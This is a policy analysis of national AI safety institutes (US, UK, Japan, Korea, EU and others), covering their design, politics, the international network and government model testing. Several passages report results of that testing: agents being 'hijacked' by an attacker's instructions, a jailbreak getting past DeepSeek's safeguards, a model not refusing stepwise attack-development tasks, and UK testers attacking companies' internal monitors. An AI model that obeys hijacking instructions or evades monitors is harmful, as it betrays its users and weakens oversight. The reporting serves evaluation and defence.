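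The institute answered to NIST's director, who reported to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In early 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. By then Britain's team had been hiring for more than six months.

The British had begun by recruiting researchers, while Raimondo began by asking for outside help. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* quotes her summit speech: "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." The next day NIST invited organisations to join a consortium, and more than 200 did. EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, a secondary source, puts the membership at over 280 by December 2024. NIST had relied on outsiders in the same way for its encryption contest and its Cybersecurity Framework. A consortium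 also lets companies help design the tests that will later apply to them.

Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute in May 2024, as a second AI summit opened in Seoul. MeriTalk summarised the initial mission as advancing the science of measuring AI safety, evaluating models and systems, and writing guidelines for testing and for reducing risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also announced plans for a global network of safety institutes. The network would meet in the San Francisco area, where the American institute had recently established a presence near many of the leading developers. The department maintained that "safety fosters innovation", presenting the institute as a help to industry well before "innovation" was added to the institute's name.

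### Why NIST, and what else was possible

Raimondo justified the choice by citing NIST's long history of developing standards. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, emphasised its ability to bring companies, civil society and government agencies together. Both claims were fair, but neither official explained in the announcement why NIST would be a better host than another body. NIST's record on standards was only indirect evidence that it could test frontier models.

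The most obvious alternative to NIST was the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have supercomputers and secret knowledge of nuclear weapons. In the same executive order, Biden gave the department 270 days to plan its own tools for evaluating AI, covering at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats and dangers to critical infrastructure and energy security. NIST would write general methods with industry, while the Energy Department would build tests that drew on its specialist knowledge. This split made sense for nuclear risks, where NIST had no particular expertise, but it left both agencies working on biological risks and testing facilities.

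### Grants, an appointment and scientific standards

The institute had its first dispute with Congress within two months. In mid-December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to award through the institute. They criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for the money, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, which cites Politico. They were particularly worried about a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a large think tank.

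RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics feared that a small group of donors and researchers was gaining too much influence over the government's priorities. The committee members told NIST to hold AI safety research to the same scientific standards as other federally funded research. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process", according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

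The lawmakers' complaint was about procedure, and it was reasonable whatever the quality of RAND's research. A competition lets rival groups show they could do the work better, and it protects the funder against charges of favouritism. A competition also takes time, and NIST had a 270-day deadline. The British Taskforce had been working since September with a RAND team, one of several partners it chose for speed.

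A second dispute followed in early 2024. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign because Raimondo was about to give Paul Christiano a senior post at the institute. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and helped pioneer a widely used method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a priority.

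The employees reportedly feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Many critics of effective altruism thought its concern with human extinction distracted from harms people could already measure, such as bias and fraud. The sources also complained that managers had rushed the appointment through on Raimondo's orders.

VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous sources, so it is evidence that some people at NIST were unhappy, but not that most were. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that the order required. But Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to carefully measuring things that exist, were apprehensive about an institute that would evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models. Raimondo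 still appointed Christiano in April.

NIST's shortage of specialists contributed to both disputes. In 2023 the people who knew how to test a model for catastrophic risks mostly worked for AI companies or belonged to a small research community with shared funders and ideas, so any new institute would have had to draw on them. Christiano joined the advisory board of Britain's Taskforce that year, and several of the Taskforce's partners came from the same community. NIST had more to lose, because its reputation depended on methods that people of any outlook could accept.

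### Cruz's objections and the industry letter

The institute existed only because the Commerce Department had created it to carry out an executive order, and a new president could revoke the order. In July 2024 the Republican Party's election platform promised to revoke it. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, had introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in law. On 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend the bill and vote on it.

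Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, tried to stop it. He filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reported that he also tried to remove the provision establishing the institute. An amendment to cancel Biden's order failed 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024).

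Cruz called the body a "radical AI Safety Institute" and said White House political officials and members of big tech ran it. He argued that Biden had put NIST in charge of standards that agencies would later use to regulate AI, and that this would hold American companies back in a race with China. He also objected that NIST's guidance for generative AI treated misinformation, environmental damage and social bias as major risks.

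Cantwell replied, correctly, that the institute's guidelines were voluntary, but this did not fully answer Cruz, because Biden's order had already linked NIST's guidance to compulsory reports. Cruz's claim about who ran the institute was weaker. Raimondo, a political appointee, had chosen its leaders, and companies sat in its consortium, but the institute was part of NIST and under NIST's director.

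Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) describes another failed amendment, which would have required Congress's approval before the government could make any technology agreement with a foreign country. Cruz feared that officials would use such agreements to import European rules. The amendment could have complicated the formal partnership with Britain's institute that Raimondo had promised at Bletchley.

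The committee accepted some of Cruz's changes. One would have required the White House to tell agencies to keep certain ideas about race and sex out of their AI policies. Another, according to Nextgov, would have kept people linked to large technology companies out of AI policy work. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. Several Republicans, including Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, were among the bill's sponsors, so Cruz did not speak for his whole party.

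The institute had wide support outside Congress. Two days before the vote, 50 groups urged the committee to put it into law. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the signatories, quoted their argument that a statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a voice in developing standards. In October, ARI and a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), organised a second letter, in which they and 64 other organisations asked the leaders of both chambers to pass such a law by the end of the session (ITI and ARI, 2024). By then the House Science Committee, whose members had criticised NIST's grants the previous December, had approved a bill of its own.

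Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed, as did groups that wanted much stricter control of AI, such as the Center for AI Policy and Encode Justice. They asked for an institute at NIST with enough resources to do research and test models before release. They argued mainly that other countries were founding institutes, and that without its own the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules".

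The letter shows that leading developers were comfortable with NIST as a host. It is weaker evidence that the institute would protect the public, because companies have reasons to prefer voluntary testing to regulation. The safety groups could support the institute as a first step towards stronger rules, while the companies could hope it would make them unnecessary. Congress ended its session without passing either bill.

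### Speed, neutrality and legal protection

Putting the institute in a ministry helped Britain move quickly. The Prime Minister's backing helped the Taskforce recruit researchers and obtain promises of access to models, so the institute had a working team on the day it opened. Its staff could also take findings straight to policymakers. Leung later served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser while still the institute's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

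Being part of DSIT limited the British institute's independence. If the institute found a serious fault in a model from a company that DSIT was courting for investment, the same ministers would have to deal with both the fault and the investment. The institute also lacked NIST's experience of turning tests into methods that other laboratories could repeat, and it would have to persuade other bodies to adopt its methods.

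In the United States, NIST offered more distance from daily politics and had a long record of working with industry. Companies that feared a regulator were willing to support it. But the agency depended on outside experts from the start, and the disputes over RAND and Christiano damaged the neutrality that was supposed to be its main advantage. Reports that Raimondo had pushed through a senior appointment suggested that a standards agency offers limited protection from a determined minister.

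Neither institute had a law of its own. Britain's survived Sunak's loss of office in July 2024 only because the new ministers chose to keep it. In the United States, the law protected NIST's general functions, but the Commerce Secretary could decide the institute's name, leaders and mission. Under the Cantwell-Young bill, a later government would have had to ask Congress before abolishing the institute. The bill would not have guaranteed any money, because it was an authorisation and not an appropriation.

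## How other countries organised their institutes, 2024 to 2026

Japan set up its institute in February 2024, after Britain and the United States. Over the next two years Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India, China, Australia and the European Union also set up institutes or gave the job to existing organisations. As hosts, they used research institutes, ministries responsible for industry or technology, networks of existing bodies and, in the EU's case, a regulator. None followed the United States in choosing a standards agency.

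*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Two years later, Japan's institute still has no power to regulate, but the rest of that description no longer fits it well.

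### Japan: an institute inside a promotion agency

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is part of the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. Until 2026, IPA's English name was the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies help run the institute. According to introductory slides by J-AISI (2026), a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses the institute's projects.

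Five technical organisations, including IPA itself, work with the institute under partnership agreements. One is the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), which contains Japan's national measurement laboratory and is therefore a rough counterpart to NIST. Japan made AIST a partner instead of the host.

J-AISI issues no fines or approvals, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* points out. Its main products have been guides that help businesses decide what to check in an AI system, how to attack it to find its flaws, and how to respond when it fails. In September 2025 it released free software that turns some of this advice into tests. J-AISI also does more formal standards work than its host would suggest. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says that members of its standards team help run Japan's side of the international committee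 on AI standards and chaired the drafting of two Japanese standards.

The stated purpose of Japan's AI Safety Institute is as much to spread AI as to make it safe. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, gives it the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The wording of this aim follows the national AI plan (Cabinet Office, 2026), which sets out to create "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The institute's first mission is to help good AI products spread, its second is to speed up innovation and make Japanese industry more competitive, and its third is to prevent harm to people's lives and property and to national security. The director, Akiko Murakami, kept this order when she presented the institute's work in May 2026 (Murakami's *JAI-Trust* slides).

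METI tied the institute even more closely to industry. The ministry's January 2026 spending plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, justifies a stronger institute on the grounds that private investment in AI should follow. METI reasons that Japan is poorly prepared to investigate accidents involving advanced AI, which may put companies off using the technology. The plan's targets include one guide, two pieces of testing software, three datasets and a certification scheme.

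This is a coherent argument for public testing. But if success is measured by investment, a programme whose test many products fail will look like a failure, even when the test results are correct.

In its draft plan, the Cabinet Office concluded that as of April 2026 J-AISI lacked the staff and money to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so had produced little more than guides for companies. Others had done much of the work that J-AISI published under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics had made a dataset for it, and contractors including NEC had built its automatic testing software. Nobody at J-AISI was checking models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

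J-AISI had 31 staff at the time, some of whom also worked at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Murakami was still a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. The institute had received ¥380 million from a supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year. The supplementary budget for 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's draft), 23 times as much.

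In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for about 200 staff at J-AISI, similar to Britain's institute. The Cabinet Office plans slower growth, to 60 people in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028. To add staff quickly, the government asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials for a year or two each. These officials can help with administration and policy, but J-AISI will still need specialists to test a frontier model.

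More money will not solve all of J-AISI's problems. Its status report calls it a "virtual organization" whose participants have different rules for handling information. Several layers of governance slow it down, and limits on civil-service pay make it hard to recruit. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed letting the institute pay more than the civil service does and giving it regular grants, a more stable source of funding than supplementary budgets. Under METI's plan, some of the new money goes through IPA to private contractors, so J-AISI could end up with more tools but still too few people able to judge them.

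Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) would also need developers' consent to access unreleased models. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods and developing tests. Japan's Cabinet revised the national plan on 14 July 2026, after Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. According to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*, the revision calls for a substantial increase in J-AISI's capabilities because of the growing danger of cyberattacks.

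### South Korea and Singapore: research institutes

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it was not a regulator and promised companies help so that safety rules would not become obstacles, including when they expanded abroad. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the institute started with eight people, all from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30.

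South Korea then gave its institute a basis in law, which the British and American institutes did not have. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* reports that the law gives the institute the job of researching and analysing AI safety risks. A later minister would therefore find it harder to drop that job.

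The Act covers both promotion and protection. In the official English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the article on the safety institute is in a chapter on "sound development" and trust, and the next chapter is about fostering the AI industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for both. South Korea's testers therefore work in an institute separate from its regulators, but both answer to the same minister.

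The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wanted to change what the institute does. South Korea's AI law imposes extra safety duties on models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objected that computing power does not reliably predict risk. ITIF proposed that the institute test models already in use in sensitive sectors, record their failures and publish its findings. It also wanted the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, the country's measurement laboratory, to help set performance requirements for AI. That laboratory, like Japan's, would have been the obvious host for a national institute under the American design.

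In May 2024, Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million for research into privacy-protection and other technologies. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes Singapore's media and technology industries.

The university supplies researchers who can publish their work, and the authority supplies contacts with companies and a route into policy. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparative study by the Centre for Future Generations, found that the Singaporean centre has a wider scope than most institutes and so must balance safety against interests such as innovation and AI adoption. The Singaporean centre cannot require a developer to submit a model.

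### Canada, Australia and India: ministries and their partners

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 within the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The government promised C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research charity, runs an academic research programme for the institute, while the National Research Council carries out projects on the government's priorities.

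The National Research Council is also Canada's national measurement institute, so Canada used such a body more directly than most countries did, though the ministry kept control. The arrangement suits research better than rapid testing, because an academic project can take years and developers may release several models in that time. In July 2025 the Canadian and British institutes announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI under human control and in line with human values.

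Australia joined international work on AI safety long before it had an institute. In November 2025 it announced one with A$29.9 million in funding, to open in early 2026 within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The same department contains the National Measurement Institute, but the government set up the new institute separately.

Some Australians thought the sum too small. QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), a reposted opinion article, called for up to A$100 million a year. Its argument was largely commercial, presenting AI safety as a fast-growing industry that Australia could lead. It treated safety testing as a product in its own right, whereas METI hopes testing will encourage people to buy AI.

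In June 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) examined whether India needed an institute. The government announced one in January 2025 on a "hub and spoke" plan. The hub is an office in the IndiaAI Mission, the technology ministry's programme for building up the country's AI industry. The spokes are universities and other partners that do research on subjects such as bias and deepfakes.

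Organising its institute as a group of separate research projects let India start without hiring a large central team and put the work near people who know the country's languages and social problems. But this arrangement is poorly suited to testing an unreleased model at short notice.

### France and China: networks of existing bodies

France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a government unit that examines digital platforms, and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. The Prime Minister's office for defence and national security leads it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

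France's institute analyses risks to national security, supports AI regulation, and evaluates the performance and reliability of models. One of its members, the laboratory LNE, already tests and certifies products, so of the countries covered here, France comes closest to having a body like NIST do the testing. The other members can draw on LNE's experience, but LNE doesn't control them.

A network is quick and cheap to set up because its members already have staff and budgets. But each member keeps its own management and priorities, so there may be no one responsible for making sure that an urgent test happens. J-AISI's complaints about its many partners show how this can go wrong, even though J-AISI has a secretariat and a director.

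China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It brings together universities, state research bodies and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The members do the research and testing, while the association mostly represents them abroad. It is not a regulator, but other state agencies can order companies to comply with AI rules.

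### The EU AI Office: testing with legal force

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel developers to cooperate and can fine them. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can demand documents and information from developers. If these do not show whether a model complies, or if the Commission suspects serious risks across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for the evaluation, including to its source code.

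The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the office can use them well.

Even with legal powers, the office needs experts who can recognise a misleading answer, choose the right test and defend the result in court. Developers may also be more guarded with it than with a tester they cooperate with voluntarily.

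The office also has the dual mandate that critics of industry ministries worry about. The Centre for Future Generations grouped it with Singapore's centre for this reason. J-AISI's status report describes a single Commission team that handles the law and promotes the use of AI. The AI Act is meant to encourage the uptake of trustworthy AI as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

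The EU left the writing of technical standards mainly to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU thus combined testing with enforcement and kept standards work separate, while the United States combined testing with measurement at NIST and left enforcement out.

### The designs compared

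| Body | Host and legal status | Money and staff | Powers over developers | Promotion of industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: J-AISI | Part of IPA, a public agency under METI and the Digital Agency | ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget; about 30 staff in March 2026 | None | In its stated purpose |
| South Korea | Part of ETRI, a state research institute; named in the AI Basic Act | 8 staff at the start, about 30 planned | None of its own | In the same Act and ministry |
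| Singapore | University centre chosen by the government | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 | None | In the centre's wider scope |
| Canada | Industry ministry, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | C$50 million over five years | None | In the ministry's role |
| Australia | Industry ministry | A$29.9 million at its announcement | None | In the ministry's role |
| India | Hub in the IndiaAI Mission, with research partners | Part of the mission's budget | None | In the mission's purpose |
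| France: INESIA | Network with no legal identity of its own | Members' own staff and budgets | None of its own | Through the economy ministry |
| China | Association of existing bodies | Members' own staff and budgets | None | In its name |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | About 60 staff by J-AISI's count | Can demand information, test models, restrict them and impose fines | In the AI Act and the office's own work |

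Governments outside the United States evidently valued measurement skills but did not think they had to put a measurement body in charge. France made its national measurement laboratory a full member of the network, Canada and Japan made theirs partners, and South Korea and Australia kept theirs outside the institute. These choices do not show that NIST was the wrong host, since most of these laboratories had a smaller role in computer security than NIST did.

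Apart from the EU's, the institutes have no legal powers, but their testing is still connected to regulation. J-AISI is due to give technical support to government investigations under Japan's AI law, for example into deepfakes and copyright infringement. INESIA is also tasked with supporting regulation. A company dealing with either body has to consider where its information might go, even though neither body can fine it.

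Japan's Cabinet Office sorted the institutes differently, by what they do. Its draft groups Britain and the United States as governments that build their own ability to test models. It describes the EU, with France, as relying on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea as relying on open tools and the research community. Japan hopes to combine the strengths of all three approaches. In this grouping, Britain's ministry and America's standards agency produced much the same kind of institute, which suggests that the host may matter less than the decision to hire testers.

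But the comparison can't show which kind of host works best. There are only about a dozen institutes, most less than three years old, and each country chose its host for reasons that also affect the results. Britain's institute has far more staff than Japan's, better access to leading developers and an earlier start. Any of these could explain why it has tested more models, even if ministries have no advantage as hosts.

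Even the staff numbers are uncertain. On 31 March 2026, J-AISI's report put the US centre's staff at about 60. A week later, the Cabinet Office's draft put it at about 30, using information from 2024. For the EU AI Office, J-AISI's figure of 60 is about half the Commission's published total, perhaps because J-AISI left out people who don't work on safety. Budgets are even harder to compare, since some cover one year and others five, and networks such as INESIA spend money that appears in their members' accounts.

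Japan may soon provide better evidence, because it is greatly increasing J-AISI's budget while keeping the institute at IPA. If J-AISI starts testing frontier models well, its main problem was probably a lack of money. If it has 100 staff and still relies on contractors and guides, its host and layers of governance are more likely to be the cause.

### The International Network

Ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Members did not need an institute, and Australia joined without one. China and India were not members, and they were still not on J-AISI's list of July 2026.

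CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* traced the network's purpose to a statement by leaders in Seoul. The leaders wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety" and make the institutes' work compatible, but they set no specific goals or methods. The network's members chose joint tests as one of their first projects.

Measurement laboratories regularly compare results by testing the same sample. If one finds twice as much lead in a piece of paint as another, at least one has a problem with its instruments or method. The joint tests applied this idea to AI models. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download from Meta. They examined its general knowledge, use of several languages, and tendency to add false information when answering from a supplied text.

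The second exercise covered ten languages. Testers examined whether safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English, and whether software could grade the answers as reliably as people. They concluded that people still had to check the software's grades. The third exercise examined AI agents, focusing on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The network published reports on both exercises at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

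These exercises were about methods, so they did not certify any model as safe. They were still useful to small institutes. J-AISI could not evaluate frontier models alone, but it could take part in tests in Japanese. The larger institutes also benefited, because they gained native speakers who could spot errors that a translation would hide. The network was less help with secret tests of unreleased models, because developers make agreements with particular governments and confidentiality would be harder to protect among ten members.

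In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator of the group, which the United States had launched. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names that year.

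The network's stated purpose also changed. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network describes its work as strengthening the science behind evaluation to build trust and support "confident adoption". That work can still include testing for dangerous capabilities, but it can also cover almost any other property of a model. The narrower technical focus may have helped keep together governments that disagreed about AI risk.

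The network's agreements so far have been basic. Members published a first set of shared principles for the India summit in February 2026, including that testers should be clear about the purpose of an evaluation. They then discussed best practice for evaluations in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network's July 2026 guide to automated tests is more detailed.

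The network cannot require anyone to use these methods. But the EU AI Office is a member and can now test models to enforce the law, so it could use methods the network recommends when deciding whether a developer has complied.

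## What government testing has produced, 2024 to 2026

AI companies test their own models and can pay private laboratories to test them too. Public testing is worth the money only if it adds something this testing doesn't, such as a comparison that no company would publish or the discovery of a fault that a developer then fixes. By late 2026 the American and British institutes had published enough for outsiders to judge the comparisons, but the evidence that public testing led developers to fix faults is much weaker.

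### How testers get access

Britain's institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The US centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 the centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five.

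These agreements let the centre test a model before and after release. Testing can take place in classified settings, which matters when a test draws on secret knowledge of weapons. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the centre convenes. Beyond safety, NIST expects the agreements to help the government understand international competition in AI.

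Developers often remove some safeguards for these tests. This helps show what a criminal could do with the model if they got past the safeguards, or stole the weights and removed them. Ordinary customers can't get these versions, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the tests.

Britain obtains access through broader deals. The government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with UK AISI. A separate partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications, according to AISI's review of 2025. In July 2026 the institute described attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, which requires access to the companies' defences as well as their models.

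Microsoft announced partnerships with both governments in May 2026. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it offered its technical expertise to improve testing methods. Testers with small staffs need that help, but it carries the same risk of company influence as NIST's consortium.

The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few. A secret evaluation can still do good if the developer fixes the problems it reveals, but the public can't check whether that happened.

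### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share access and research, and exchange staff. They published two joint evaluations that year, both of American models they had tested before release. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, in December, OpenAI's o1.

The models tested are now long out of date, but the tests still matter as a precedent because two governments examined the same unreleased model and could compare their findings. Neither company is known to have changed its model because of the results. The tests produced no standard, though the institutes later used the experience to write guidance.

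### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the US centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), some public and some that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found the widest performance gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

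The differences in security were larger. The centre tested agents for "hijacking", in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from the job its user gave it. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models. When the centre used a common jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

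A company about to give an agent access to its staff's email would want to know the risk of hijacking, and DeepSeek had little reason to publish such a result. But there is no sign that the report led DeepSeek to fix the problem. When the centre evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model seven months later, it published results on capability and cost but none on hijacking.

The centre next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It trailed the leading American models in cyber and software tasks. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but the test had 58 problems, so the gap was less than one problem. In CAISI's test of political censorship, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English, so testing only in English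 would have missed most of this agreement.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the best evidence that an outside tester can add to a developer's own results. In DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The centre adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine scores from different benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the models' right and wrong answers. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

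The centre reports ability on a scale where each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The individual scores show where the gap came from:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
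|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Not public | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Not public | 78% | 44% |

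The gap is small on three of the public tests and more than 30 points on both non-public ones. This is what one would expect if DeepSeek had trained on published questions, but it isn't proof. The gap is even larger on the hacking challenges, which are also public. On the science and mathematics tests, both models are so close to full marks that a large gap is impossible.

The eight-month figure depends on the centre's choices. The centre gave five subject areas equal weight, so someone who needs help only with mathematics would notice almost no lag. It also limited how much text its agents could process on each task. UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

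DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report. The centre chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But a private evaluator could have done the same, and the non-governmental ARC Prize Foundation supplied the abstract puzzles. The government contributed by building some unseen tests and running the whole set on rival companies' models under the same conditions.

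In July 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had claimed that the model fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. The centre found that it performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's safeguards as mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing attacks step by step without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

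These findings could help Z.ai improve its next model, but they can't make existing copies safer. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and remove the safeguards.

### Whether the comparisons serve trade policy

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek report as a contest between American and "adversary AI", and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) traced the report to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for evaluations of Chinese models. The centre that evaluated DeepSeek was also promoting its American competitors. Its March 2026 list of priorities, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), included shaping the international environment to help American AI spread.

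Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the 2025 report protectionism disguised as security research. Hartford develops open models and so has an interest in the dispute, but some of the criticisms are specific enough to check:

- The centre used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce.
- It left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral.
- It looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias.
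- It blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which doesn't have to send data anywhere.

The point about downloaded copies is correct for privacy, but it doesn't apply to the hijacking and jailbreak results, because those weaknesses remain when someone runs the model at home. The complaint about open models is partly wrong, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. But the main comparison on hijacking was with American frontier models, and a comparison with other open models would be more useful to a buyer who needs one.

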